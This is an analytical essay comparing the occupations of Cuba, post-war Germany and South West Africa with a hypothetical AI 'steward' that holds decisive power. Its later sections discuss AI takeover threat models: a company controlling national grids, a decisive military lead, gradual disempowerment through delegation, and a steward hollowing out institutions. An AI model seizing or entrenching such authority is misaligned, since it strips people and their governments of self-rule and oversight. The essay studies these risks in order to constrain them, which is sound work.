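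In *Neely v. Henkel (No. 1)* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Neely, who was accused of theft in occupied Cuba. Justice Harlan wrote that Spain and other nations had to treat Cuba as if the United States had conquered it, but that between the United States and Cuba, the island was "territory held in trust for the inhabitants of Cuba to whom it rightfully belongs". The United States would surrender it when the inhabitants had set up a stable government by their own voluntary action. Until then, the occupier had inherited enough of Spain's authority to owe the population protection and to prosecute theft. Neely had claimed that the Spanish penal code covered only Spain's own employees, but the courts answered that Spain's successor had become "the public" that he had robbed.

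The same opinion left no one to enforce the trust. Harlan wrote that courts were not competent to say how long the United States could rightfully stay, because only the political branches could decide when pacification was complete. No Cuban was a party to the case. The judges were part of the trustee's own government, and they described the trust to explain why an American defendant should stand trial. The Cuban insurgent army had disbanded in 1899 in return for $75 a man.

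Seven weeks after the judgment, on 2 March 1901, Congress set terms for leaving Cuba by passing the Platt Amendment as a rider to the army's budget. The amendment was named after Senator Orville Platt but was mostly the work of Elihu Root, the Secretary of War. In its opening, Congress claimed to be fulfilling the promise of 1898. The president could leave Cuba to its people as soon as they had a constitution that accepted eight terms, which the National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* reproduces. Cuba could not sign treaties that impaired its independence or take on debts it could not service from ordinary revenue. It had to continue the army's sanitation plans, sell or lease land for naval stations, leave the Isle of Pines outside its borders for the time being, and repeat all of these terms in a permanent treaty.

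Two of the terms matter most for the comparison. Under Article III, Cuba consented to American intervention to preserve its independence and to maintain a government adequate to protect "life, property, and individual liberty". Under Article IV, Cuba "ratified and validated" everything the United States had done during the occupation. The Cubans thus gave up the chance to review the occupier's acts, as the Dutch would after their liberation, before they had a government of their own. Their constitutional convention accepted the terms in June 1901 by 16 votes to 11, knowing that the American army would otherwise stay.

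Whether the Platt Amendment broke the promise of 1898 is debatable. Its defenders could say that the Teller Amendment had left "pacification" undefined, and that a bankrupt or chaotic Cuba would have attracted European creditors with warships. But Congress had also disclaimed control in the Teller Amendment, and an indefinite right to intervene is a form of control. Congress kept the most visible part of its promise, since the troops left and Cubans took office, but it had also written the promise, interpreted it and certified that it had carried it out.

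The handover was orderly. The army took a census in 1899, which counted 1,572,797 people, and held municipal elections in June 1900. Elections for a constitutional convention, a legislature and presidential electors followed. On 20 May 1902 General Wood transferred the government to President Tomás Estrada Palma, and the two exchanged letters agreeing that Cuba would run the Isle of Pines until a treaty settled its ownership. Americans had already bought land there in the hope that the island would become American. An importer sued over the duty on cigars from the island, arguing that he owed none because it was American soil. Chief Justice Fuller ruled against him in 1907, writing that "all the world knew" the island was part of Cuba. Even Root, by then Secretary of State, had written in 1905 that the United States had no substantial claim to it. The Senate did not approve the treaty giving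 up the claim until 1925.

In 1906 the United States used its right to intervene and sent its army back to Cuba. Estrada Palma had won a disputed re-election, his opponents had taken up arms, and he asked Washington to step in. When American mediators tried to arrange a compromise, he and his ministers resigned, leaving no government. William Howard Taft, then Secretary of War, proclaimed a provisional government that would follow the Cuban constitution as far as it could and fly the Cuban flag. It lasted until January 1909. According to the National Archives, the United States intervened again in 1912, 1917 and 1920. Both a Cuban leader who was losing at home and an opponent who wanted the president out now had a reason to provoke an American intervention.

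The United States and Cuba abrogated the Platt Amendment by treaty in 1934, after a revolution in Cuba and as part of Franklin Roosevelt's Good Neighbor policy. The new treaty again confirmed that the acts of the first occupation were valid. It also continued the lease of the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which the United States still occupies, until both governments agree to end the lease or the United States abandons the base.

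### Germany from 1945

On 5 June 1945 Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States assumed "supreme authority with respect to Germany", including every power of its government, its high command and its local councils. In the same declaration they said they were not annexing the country. They had arrested the last German government, under Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz, two weeks earlier, and there was no German government in exile.

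Lawyers argued for years about what this meant for Germany's legal status. In *Stimmen des Auslandes zur Rechtslage Deutschlands* (1950), a survey of foreign opinion, Ulrich Meister sorted the answers into three groups. Some writers thought the German state had ended, others that it survived under a new kind of occupation, and the rest that the ordinary law of occupation still applied.

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had emigrated to the United States, led the first group. He relied on the doctrine of *debellatio*, under which a completely defeated state can cease to exist and the victor may take sovereignty over its land. He reasoned that occupation under the Hague Regulations requires a war, and a war requires two states. In his view, the Allies had destroyed the German state by abolishing the Dönitz government, which ended both the war and the Hague limits. The four powers were therefore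 joint sovereigns, though their declaration did not use the word.

If Germany did still exist, Kelsen wrote, the Hague Regulations applied in full, many Allied measures violated them, and a future German government might hold the Allies responsible. He saw no third possibility, so victors who wanted to be free of an occupant's limits would have to accept that they had taken the country.

Britain treated Germany as an existing enemy state when it wanted to keep a German interned, but not when a German mayor asked about the limits on its powers. In 1946 a German named Kuechenmeister, whom the British had interned, asked an English court to release him. The Foreign Secretary certified that Britain was still at war with Germany, and the Attorney General told the judges that the country was in "belligerent occupation" of it. Yet General Sir Brian Robertson wrote to the mayor of Essen that the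 Hague rules had been drafted without such a situation in mind. He said that because the commanders held supreme authority, there was "no limit on their powers save those which they choose to adopt". Israeli government lawyers later did something similar over the West Bank.

Robert Jennings, a British lawyer who later became president of the International Court of Justice, made the best legal case for a third possibility. He conceded that the declaration did not fit existing categories easily, "if it fits at all". Older writers had assumed that a total victory would end in either a peace treaty or annexation, so they had no name for a victor that did neither. Jennings argued that because the Allies had been entitled to annex Germany, they were also entitled to do less and take over only its government. He added that it would be a damaging anachronism to apply the ordinary rules to the occupation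 of a state that had waged aggressive total war.

Jennings's main argument depends on a right of conquest, a respectable premise in 1946 that has since disappeared from the law, so no later holder can use it. The argument is doubtful even if that right is accepted, because the power to govern a country without annexing it was not simply part of the power to annex it. A state that annexes a country usually has to treat the inhabitants as its own nationals or subjects, under its own law. The Allies took the power of government without that relationship, and disputed that they had an occupant's duties, which would have taken its place.

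Two writers in Meister's second group compared the arrangement to a trust. The Swiss jurist Georges Sauser-Hall called it a fiduciary occupation because it aimed to develop the population's political life. André Gros, a French lawyer, called it a temporary guardianship and cited Harlan's phrase about Cuba. Lawyers for the American military government made the same comparison with Cuba in an unpublished opinion of March 1947. Both Gros and these lawyers said little about what happened to Cuba after 1901.

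Another Swiss writer, Franz Peter, objected that the Allies had occupied Germany to prevent another war and secure their own interests, not to benefit the Germans. He also thought that a trustee ought to have less room to interfere than a wartime occupant, whereas the Allies claimed more. Gerson later argued that a trustee-occupant could change more than an ordinary one. The two views are compatible if the limits depend on the purpose of a change. A trustee would then have more freedom than an occupant to reform laws for the inhabitants, but less freedom to use the territory for the trustee's own security, whereas the Allies wanted the freedom to do both.

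In December 1947 a Nuernberg Military Tribunal of American judges, which was trying German judges and prosecutors for their part in Nazi crimes, held that the Hague limits bind an army that enters a country whose government still exists and whose allies are still fighting. The Allies in Germany were not subject to those limits, but because government, industry and food supply had collapsed, they had an "imperative humanitarian duty of far wider scope" to rebuild administration and foster local democracy. The tribunal quoted an article by John Fried, who explained the Hague limits by the chance that the ousted sovereign might win the land back at any moment. That explanation did not apply to Germany because the war there was already decided.

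Fried's explanation is good history, and it resembles Blum's reasoning, which used post-war Germany as its main precedent. But the tribunal replaced the Hague rules, which mostly list things an occupant may not do, with a duty to rebuild the country's institutions. Such a duty also gives the occupant power to reshape those institutions, and no German could go to court to complain that the Allies were carrying it out badly.

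The Red Cross had already objected to the idea that surrender removed the limits. In September 1946 Max Huber, a Swiss lawyer and former judge writing as its president, told the American Secretary of State that although German and Japanese forces had surrendered without the usual reservations, the defeated powers had not abandoned the benefits of the Hague and Geneva conventions for their nationals. He shifted the question from whether a state survived to whether its people were still entitled to protection. Three years later the drafters of the Fourth Geneva Convention partly adopted his answer. Under Article 6, some of the convention lapses a year after fighting ends, but an occupant must follow many of its articles, including the bans on settlement and deportation, for as long as it exercises the functions of government.

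Algot Bagge, a Swedish supreme court judge, found the weakest point in the Allied position. The Allies relied on the absence of a German government, he wrote in 1949, but they could have appointed one or let the Germans elect one after the surrender, and had decided against it for political reasons. A power that prevents a government from forming should not gain wider rights from its absence. This seems right, and it would also apply to McKinley's refusal to recognise the Cuban republic. Bagge's own conclusion, that the Hague Regulations applied as they stood, is harder to accept because they would have required the Allies to respect existing German law, including the Nuremberg race laws. The American opinion of 1947 suggested a middle position, that the regulations did not literally apply but many of them expressed principles that bind any victor. The lawyers traced these principles to "the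 laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". Those words come from a clause in the Hague convention named after Fedor de Martens, the jurist who had defended Russia's reforms in Bulgaria.

The four powers occupying Germany restrained one another less than might have been expected. According to GHDI's *Statement by the Governments of the United Kingdom, the United States* (1945), each commander-in-chief held supreme authority in his own zone, while a Control Council of all four, which had to be unanimous, dealt with matters affecting Germany as a whole. Any one of them could therefore block a joint decision, but none could stop what another did in its own zone. France, which had not attended the Potsdam conference, used its vote in 1945 to prevent the central German administrative departments that the other three had agreed on. The historian Chris Knowles notes that each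 ally ran its zone more or less independently for the first two years. The Soviet Union expropriated estates and factories in its zone without needing the others' consent. Its delegation walked out of the council in March 1948.

The veto therefore protected the Germans poorly. It mostly stopped the four powers from creating a German body that could have received control. The powers' rivalry probably helped the population more, because by 1948 the Western governments wanted West Germany as a partner, but that change of policy could have gone the other way.

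Allied control of Germany ended in stages. In the Potsdam report of August 1945, the Allies had declared that they would let the German people prepare to rebuild their life "on a democratic and peaceful basis" (Truman Library 1945). *International law and the occupation of Germany 1944-1950* dates the main change to 21 September 1949, when the Federal Republic was established and the Western powers limited the exercise of their supreme authority to certain defined fields. The Western occupation formally ended in May 1955. Under a settlement convention that came into force at the same time, West Germany accepted that rights and obligations created by the occupation authorities remained valid. It also barred its nationals from claims against the Allies over the occupation, and so gave up the lawsuit that Kelsen had predicted a future German government would bring.

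The four powers kept their rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole until a treaty of 1990, which came into force in March 1991. Poland and the Soviet Union kept the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, about a quarter of Germany's 1937 territory, from which most of the German population had fled or been expelled. In practice, the Allies' promise not to annex Germany had never covered those provinces. West Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1973 that the German Reich had survived the collapse of 1945 but lacked the institutions to act. Courts seldom declare their own state extinct, so the ruling is better evidence of West German policy than of an error in Kelsen's view that the German state had ceased to exist.

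### South West Africa, 1946 to 1990

South African troops took South West Africa from Germany in 1915, and Germany renounced the colony in the Treaty of Versailles. In 1920 the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern it. The League's covenant called the well-being of the peoples of such territories "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa could apply its own laws and govern the territory as an integral part of itself. In return, it had to promote the inhabitants' welfare, ban forced labour except for essential public works, build no military bases and report every year to the League's Council. It could not change the terms without the Council's consent, and other members of the League could take disputes over the mandate to the international court at The Hague. Of the three holders, only South Africa began with limits written by others and a body assigned to check them.

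The League's oversight had some effect. In the 1920s its mandates commission objected when South Africa claimed sovereignty over South West Africa in a border agreement with Portugal. The commission could question and embarrass a government, but neither it nor the League's Council could force one to comply.

The League dissolved in April 1946. South Africa asked the United Nations to agree that it could absorb the territory, and reported that it had consulted the African population through chiefs and headmen, who had approved by about six to one. Herero leaders under Hosea Kutako rejected that account and sent their case to New York with Michael Scott, an Anglican clergyman. The General Assembly refused the request. South Africa then argued that the mandate had lapsed with the League, so it had nobody to report to, and in 1949 it stopped sending reports. The other states that still held mandates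 had led them to independence, placed them under the UN's new trusteeship system, or said they would do one or the other.

In July 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa's mandate over South West Africa was still in force. The judges reasoned that South Africa's authority over the territory came from the mandate, so if the mandate had lapsed, the authority had too, and South Africa could not keep its rights while dropping its obligations. The court also held that South Africa could not change the territory's status on its own and, by twelve votes to two, that it had to report to the UN instead of the League of Nations.

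One of the two dissenters on reporting was Arnold McNair, a British judge, whose separate opinion contains the most useful idea in the litigation. McNair thought the usual question, who was sovereign over mandated territory, was a poor one because the mandate was a new institution that the old doctrine of sovereignty did not describe. He wrote that sovereignty was "in abeyance" and that if the inhabitants became an independent state, it would revive and belong to that state. In the meantime, what mattered was the rights and duties of the state in charge, which he identified by looking to the trust and similar institutions in national legal systems.

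The idea resembles what Hersch Lauterpacht, the editor of a leading textbook, had written about Germany, whose legal personality he considered suspended until an independent government could take it up. But Germany had been a state, whereas South West Africa never had, so it had no legal personality to suspend. Under McNair's version, title can remain in abeyance until its owner exists, and the holder cannot claim it in the meantime. This counters the argument, which Blum made eighteen years after McNair, that weak title elsewhere strengthens the possessor's title. McNair's version also depends on being able to identify the people who will form the new state.

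McNair disagreed with his colleagues about supervision because he found nothing that had transferred the League's role to the UN. He thought courts would have to supervise instead, because the clause on disputes had survived and every state that had belonged to the League at the end still had a legal interest in how South Africa ran the mandate.

Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members, tested this in November 1960. They accused South Africa of breaching the mandate, chiefly by imposing apartheid. In 1962 the court held by eight votes to seven that it could hear the case. In July 1966, after years of pleadings and testimony, it rejected their claims, ruling that they had no legal right or interest in the matter. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender, used his casting vote. One judge had died since 1962, another was ill and a third did not sit.

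The majority of 1966 divided the mandate's rules in two. Some gave League members a right of their own, such as the right of their missionaries to enter the territory, and a member could sue over those. The rules about how South Africa treated the inhabitants were owed to the League as a body, and individual members could not enforce them. The applicants argued that with the League gone, nobody else was left to protect the inhabitants. The majority replied that a court could not create a right to sue because one was needed, and that even the League had worked by persuasion and had no power to impose its view. The reply is accurate about the League. The result, though, was that South Africa still owed the duties and nobody could take it to court over the most important of them. (Trust lawyers call this a problem of standing.)

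Two of the judges had taken part in the argument over occupied Germany. Philip Jessup had told the Security Council in 1948 that American rights in Berlin came from Germany's total defeat. He wrote a long dissent and called the judgment unfounded in law. Gros, who had described occupied Germany as a guardianship, voted with the majority.

In the anger that followed, the General Assembly voted 114 to 2 on 27 October 1966 to end the mandate, declaring that South Africa had failed in its obligations, and took direct responsibility for the territory. South Africa ignored the vote. In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's presence there illegal, and in June 1971 the court agreed by thirteen votes to two. The judges reasoned that the general law of treaties lets one side end an agreement when the other has seriously broken it, and that the mandate had not excluded that rule. Gros dissented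 this time, along with the British judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who thought the Assembly had no power to revoke a mandate that the League itself could not have revoked without South Africa's agreement.

South Africa offered to settle the matter by a plebiscite that it would supervise jointly with the court, but the judges declined. They also held that South Africa remained responsible for what it did in the territory even though it had no title, because responsibility depends on physical control. Other states were to treat its official acts there as invalid, except for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, where refusing to recognize them would only hurt the inhabitants.

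None of this removed South Africa, which stayed for another nineteen years. In 1974 the UN's Council for Namibia, which was supposed to administer the territory but could not enter it, issued a decree that forbade anyone to extract minerals without its permission. In 1975 Britain, France and the United States vetoed a mandatory arms embargo over the territory. The Council sued the uranium company Urenco in the Netherlands under the decree in 1987, much as the Dutch government in London had used a decree from exile to pursue stolen bonds. Namibia became independent before the case produced a result.

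South Africa finally gave way under pressures that lawyers did not control. The independence movement SWAPO had been fighting since 1966, South African troops were in an expensive war in Angola, and foreign banks had stopped lending. In December 1988 South Africa agreed to carry out a 1978 UN plan in return for Cuban soldiers leaving Angola. The UN supervised an election in November 1989, in which SWAPO won 41 of the 72 seats in an assembly that then wrote the constitution. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990. South Africa kept the port of Walvis Bay until 1994, since Britain had annexed it in 1878 and it had never belonged to the German colony.

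### What the three cases have in common

| | Cuba | Germany | South West Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the limits | Congress, by its own promise | The Allies, who disputed that the Hague rules applied | The League, through the mandate |
| Who could enforce them | No court; American voters and politicians | Each ally over joint decisions, none over another's zone | The UN and the international court, without force |
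| How control ended | Transfer in 1902 to an elected government that had accepted American terms | In stages from 1949 to 1991 | UN-supervised election, then independence in 1990 |
| What the holder kept | A right to intervene until 1934, and Guantánamo Bay | Rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole until the 1990 settlement | Walvis Bay until 1994 |

The lack of a returning sovereign did not give the holder title to the whole territory in any of the three cases. No one had to find the old ruler's heir to prevent this, because the inhabitants were enough. But the holder left in all three cases, so they cannot show that holders usually leave. Puerto Rico came out of the same war and treaty as Cuba, but without a Teller Amendment, and is still American territory. The contrast suggests that the amendment's promise mattered, but does not prove it. Cuba also had an army of insurgents in 1898,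 and American sugar growers, some of them in Teller's own state, did not want Cuban sugar inside the tariff wall.

Stronger supervision did not bring an earlier exit. South Africa was supervised by far the most and stayed longest, while the United States left Cuba after three years although nobody else could make it leave. A government may attract heavy supervision because it intends to stay, and one that intends to leave may need little, so the order in which they left is weak evidence of whether supervision works.

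The three cases differ most clearly in how the holder's acts were reviewed. The United States and the Western Allies each negotiated their departure with the government that was taking over, which accepted their past acts as valid. In Namibia, outsiders had already declared South Africa's acts invalid, and the new constitution kept existing laws only until parliament repealed them or a court struck them down. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a recipient that still needs the holder to leave is badly placed to examine its record.

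All three holders, even the Allies, had to deal with states they could not simply command, which in the Allies' case were one another. Someone had also governed each territory before they arrived, so there were already legal codes to keep or repeal, offices to fill and borders within which to hold an election.

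## Whether anyone held the power of advanced AI before its steward

An AI steward's power can mean a capability that nobody had before, such as closing breaches in every country's networks within minutes. It can also mean authority over people's lives, which the capability lets the steward take from whoever had it. A steward that points only to the new capability could claim that, unlike the holders of Cuba, Germany and South West Africa, it displaced nobody.

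Before the attack in the opening scene, a regulator or minister in each country decided which districts would lose power in a shortage, and a hospital that objected could go to court. Once the company controls the grids, it makes that decision or allows the ministry to make it. The company has a new capability, but it is using it to control a decision that officials already made. One can separate the two by asking who would have made a particular decision a year earlier.

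Sometimes a steward of advanced AI would hold a power that nobody held before. If it could release a vaccine that spread from person to person, for example, it could do something no government had ever been able to do. But the release would still override authority that others had, because people could previously refuse an injection and states could license or ban vaccines.

The argument that a steward owes nothing to anyone has four steps:

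1. A temporary ruler owes its duties, such as keeping existing laws and giving up control, to whoever held the power before.
2. Before the steward had its system, nobody could do what the system does.
3. The steward therefore took its power from nobody.
4. It therefore has no such duties, and may keep the power as the first finder of an ownerless thing may keep it.

The West Bank dispute has already weakened the premise that duties are owed only to a predecessor, since an occupant owes many of them to the inhabitants. Even if the steward took its power from nobody and owed nothing to a predecessor, it would need a separate reason to call the power its own. Someone who invents a master key has not taken it from anyone, but she has no more right than before to enter other people's houses. Blum made a similar jump in his footnote, from Jordan's weak title to Israel's strong one.

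### Land that belongs to no one

International lawyers used the term *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, for territory that a state could acquire by settling it. They called this "occupation", which is different from military occupation. In December 1974 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Western Sahara had been such land when Spain colonised it. Morocco and Mauritania both said the territory had been theirs.

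In the International Court of Justice's *Western Sahara (Advisory Opinion)* (1975), the judges unanimously found that the land had not been ownerless, or *terra nullius*. They applied the law of 1884, when Spain proclaimed a protectorate over part of the coast. They found that states in that period did not treat land as *terra nullius* if its inhabitants had "a social and political organization". Most of the inhabitants of Western Sahara were nomads who moved their herds between seasonal pastures, which the tribes generally shared, but the judges found it sufficient that they had chiefs who could represent them. Spain's own royal order of December 1884 relied on agreements that the chiefs had signed.

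In its Western Sahara opinion, the International Court of Justice found that the territory had not been open to the first taker, and it did not need to decide whether the Sultan of Morocco, or anyone else, had been sovereign there. An AI steward might therefore prove that no state ever controlled the world's networks without proving that authority over the people who depend on them was open to the first taker. Those people have parliaments, courts and hospital boards, which is far more organisation than the court required.

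The court's account of nineteenth-century practice makes the colonisers look better than they were. Britain recognised no treaty with the Aboriginal peoples whose land it took in Australia. NFSA's *International Court of Justice in its Advisory Opinion on Western Sahara*, a page from Australia's film and sound archive on the Mabo land-rights case, treats the opinion as an authoritative rejection of the idea that inhabited land could be legally empty. The court also treated the right of Western Sahara's population to choose its own future as a basic assumption of the questions it had to answer. But on the day the court delivered the opinion, Morocco's king announced a mass march into the territory, most of which Morocco still controls.

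For an AI steward, the opinion's more important gap concerns consent. The judges found that states usually acquired inhabited land through agreements with local rulers, but they declined to rule on what those agreements were worth. The company in the scene has agreements too, because one ministry after another gave it access. The opinion rules out the claim that nobody was there, but not the claim that the people in charge agreed. It also doesn't prevent the company from owning the capability itself, since land without inhabitants could still be *terra nullius*.

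### Who could claim to be the prior holder

Existing states have the most obvious claim to have held this power before the steward. They ran the regulators, courts and armies whose decisions a steward would take over, and each could list what it lost. But none of them can claim to have held the worldwide capability that advanced AI would give a steward. And if only states count as prior holders, a steward that displaced a dictator would owe its duties to the dictator.

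Citizens have a claim to power that comes before their government's. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke described rulers as trustees whom the people appoint and can dismiss. On this view, the ministries never owned the authority they signed over to the company. Locke thought that a prince or legislature dissolves the government by delivering the people "into the subjection of a foreign power". He found support in William Barclay, a defender of absolute monarchy, who held that a king who hands his kingdom to another loses his own power and passes no right to the recipient. This is a good reply to a company that holds signed agreements, as long as the ministries gave up control and did not merely buy a service. It will often be hard to tell which they did. Some of what the steward took over, such as a patient's decision whether to have an operation,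 never belonged to a government.

Aguirre makes a claim on behalf of all humanity. He accepts that people may one day choose to build more "sovereign" AI systems, which he hopes would act as wise benefactors, but he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision deliberately. Humanity's claim suits advanced AI better than any state's does, because the technology affects everyone. But humanity has never made a decision as a single body, so it is hard to say that a steward took this one from it. Aguirre's argument better supports a view about who should decide next than one about who held the power before.

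The developers have the best claim to the capability. In the passages published as *Of Property and Government*, Locke argued that people own their labour, so whatever they take from nature and mix with their labour becomes theirs. AI developers can make a stronger case than a farmer who fences part of a common, because the farmer leaves less grass for the neighbours, whereas nobody had the use of the system before its developers made it. They spent billions of dollars on something that might have failed, and their customers pay for it by choice. If the public may take the system as soon as it becomes valuable, investors have less reason to pay for the next one, or for the medicines it might have found. The developers can add that if they had built nothing, everyone else would be where they were before, so people who are now at least as well off have no complaint.

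Much of this is right, and it justifies selling the system and profiting from it. Others also contributed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, traces the AI industry partly to American research spending and tax relief in the 1990s and 2000s, and the systems learn from huge amounts of other people's work. These contributions might justify a tax or a public share in the profits, but most of the developers' claim still holds.

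The claim from labour concerns ownership of a thing. In the same passage about labour, Locke wrote that every man has a property in his own person, which "no body has any right to but himself". Owning the system that runs a city's water supply does not give a company the right to decide who may stand for mayor. Locke also required that enough and as good remain for others. The developers can easily meet this condition for the capability, since anyone may try to build another system, unless their lead lets them stop others from doing so. But people who can no longer govern themselves are worse off than before, even if they are richer.

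### Where forfeited power goes

In Locke's account, power can return to the people when there is no king to take it back. He distinguished a society from its government. People form a society by agreeing to act as one body, and the society then entrusts power to a government. A government that makes itself master of the people's lives and property breaks this trust and forfeits the power, which "devolves to the people". They may then set up a new legislature. While the society lasts, the power returns to it as a whole and never to separate individuals.

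No world society exists in this sense to take over authority from an AI. Locke thought that independent states stood towards one another as individuals do in a state of nature, without a common judge. This is a smaller obstacle for displaced authority, which can be returned in parts. Control of Kenyan hospitals can return to Kenyans and control of Portuguese courts to the Portuguese, whether or not the rest of the world has organised itself. But the parts must be separable. If one system balances the electricity of thirty countries as a single network, returning one country's share may take years of engineering.

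No society ever entrusted the worldwide capability to anyone, so there is no earlier holder to return it to. Locke described the state of nature as one of equality, with "no one having more than another". That equality is a reason to object to any single holder of decisive power, but it does not identify a better holder. It may mean that people should divide or dismantle part of the capability instead of passing it on.

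Locke's scheme also fails if the society breaks up, which he thought usually happened through foreign conquest. A steward might produce the same result without an army if its services gradually replaced a country's parties, courts and newspapers. It could then truthfully report that no body remained to receive power. The steward should gain nothing from that, for the reason Bagge gave against the Allies in Germany.

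Locke wrote that "the people shall be judge" of whether a trustee has broken the trust. If the ruler refuses their judgment, Locke left them only an "appeal to heaven", by which he meant force. Force would be close to useless against a steward stronger than everyone else. Locke's point about timing is more helpful. He wrote that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, and that telling them to wait until they are in chains is "rather mockery than relief".

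### Sales, a military lead and gradual delegation

A company that sells a dominant model need not take power from anyone at first. It owns the model, and a hospital that buys access can cancel. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant imagined people delegating more and more decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, which would increase those companies' "de facto influence". Influence is less than authority, but the company does take power from its customers when they can no longer leave and it begins to make decisions they used to make, such as which patients a hospital treats first. It might then owe a steward's duties in a country whose ministries cannot work without the model, but only a seller's duties in a country that does not depend on it.

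When power comes from a decisive military lead, the authority it displaces is clearly other countries' self-government. *How to Make the Future Better*, from the research organisation Forethought, says that if AI systems improve themselves quickly enough, whichever country, international project or private company controls the most advanced ones might develop into something like a world government. In his chapter on conquest, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 16-19*, Locke compared an unjust conqueror to a robber who breaks into a house and makes the owner sign it away at the point of a dagger. He held that such promises are not binding. He also held that even the victor in a just war gains no right to rule people who did not fight him, and that they may set up a new government if theirs has gone.

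A state with such a lead might never need to invade, because its neighbours would sign whatever treaties it proposed. Locke does not say how much fear makes a promise void, and if any great inequality were enough, many ordinary treaties would fail. He is clearer that a conqueror gets no power over "those that conquered with him", so a government cannot use its lead abroad to justify ruling its own citizens more strictly. Forethought worries that even a democracy might turn autocratic once it no longer needed its people as workers or soldiers.

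The same state might also take things that nobody has. Forethought suggests that a country or company could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing resources in the solar system, where the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. The Western Sahara opinion does not apply, because asteroids have no inhabitants. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but Forethought says it is unclear which private uses would breach it. The argument that there was no prior holder is strongest here. Locke's condition that a taker leave enough for others is a better objection than a claim of earlier ownership, since whoever took most of that energy could dominate everyone on Earth without attacking them.

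Authority can also move without anyone taking it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over governments, economies and culture even if no AI system sought power. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, politicians might still vote on laws, but they would ask AI systems what to propose, how to write it and what the existing law meant. Firms and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not.

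*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) separates the right to decide from the capacity to process information and finds precedents in imperial China. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the regular civil service was slow. The eunuchs came to choose which reports the emperor saw first, and their office eventually outranked the chancellor in practice, though the emperors kept their formal authority throughout. Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu argues that such administrations absorb failures before the public sees them. The same pattern would appear if capable governments simply had fewer failures, so the argument relies more on the historical cases.

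When officials gradually delegate decisions to AI, the prior holders of power are the citizens and officials who used to make those decisions, and they all formally remain in place. The change would not meet the test for occupation, because the old government still functions in public. It would not trigger Locke's remedy either, because he expected people to act when "a long train of abuses" revealed a design, and gradual delegation may have no design behind it. The duty falls more naturally on the officials who delegate. Locke held that trustees could not give away power the people had lent them, and it should make little difference whether they do so in one treaty or in several hundred software contracts.

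Jedlička doubts that the process would run so smoothly, objecting that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict, organised resistance and changes in public opinion. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on influencing the politicians and the public who might resist it. Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but their chances of success depend on doing so while employers and governments still need them.

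Governments have always delegated, and delegation by itself is fairly harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) limits permanent disempowerment to cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of regaining it, which excludes temporary delegation and mere dependence. By that standard, a ministry that lets an AI system draft its regulations has given up little if its staff could still write them, and much more once no one on staff knows how.

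### Which earlier state a steward would have to respect

An occupant's baseline has a date, such as May 1940 in the Dutch case. An AI steward would govern during rapid change that its own system had helped to cause, and laws from a few years earlier might not cover the machines that by then ran the hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues meet a similar problem in measuring disempowerment, because many social systems have no outside reference point that shows how well they serve people.

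To compare the candidates, suppose that the steward wants to merge the hospital records of thirty countries so that its system can detect new diseases early.

| Baseline | What it would forbid | Effect on the merged records |
|---|---|---|
| The laws in force when the steward gained decisive power | Changing those laws without strict necessity | Bars the merger wherever privacy law did so on that day, unless an outbreak leaves no choice |
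| Institutions as they were before AI | Keeping decisions that people used to make | Bars any use in which the system replaces doctors' judgment |
| What people would have had without the steward | Leaving them worse off than that | Allows the merger if forecasts show fewer deaths |
| People's ability to challenge and reverse decisions | Changes that only the steward could undo | Allows the merger if each country can withdraw its records |
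| A fixed term for every measure | Continuing a measure without renewal | Allows the merger for, say, two years |

The main advantage of a dated baseline is that outsiders can check it without trusting the steward. It works for a sudden takeover but not for gradual delegation, which has no first day to use as the baseline. It also preserves bad laws along with good ones, and in a period of rapid change the steward could claim that almost anything was necessary. A baseline from before AI would cover gradual delegation, but it would forbid useful medicine, and people would argue about which year to choose.

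Judging a steward against what would have happened without it lets the steward improve things, and a well-meaning steward would probably choose this standard for itself. But nobody can observe the world without the steward, and the steward has the best forecasting system, so it would in effect be judging itself. De Martens's defence of Russian reform in Bulgaria would easily have passed this test if de Martens had been the judge.

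People's ability to reverse decisions seems the best baseline for most purposes, because it needs no date and leaves room for change, but it is harder to measure than the text of a law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human influence, to 1, for strong influence. The scale does not specify how that influence is distributed, so a high score could conceal rule by a few people. A steward could also treat someone cruelly in a way that a later government could reverse, so this baseline would need separate protections for individuals, just as occupation law has a ban on confiscating private property in addition to Article 43.

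Fixed terms work best alongside the others. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless reauthorised, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after nineteen years. Its modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. The founding states signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

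Forethought also suggests that a law could expire after AI systems had performed a set amount of computation, which would bring the review forward if progress accelerated. The steward would be running most of the computers, so someone else would have to measure the computation. Someone else would also have to vote on renewal, because otherwise the steward could extend its own measures indefinitely.

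## Who could receive control from an AI steward
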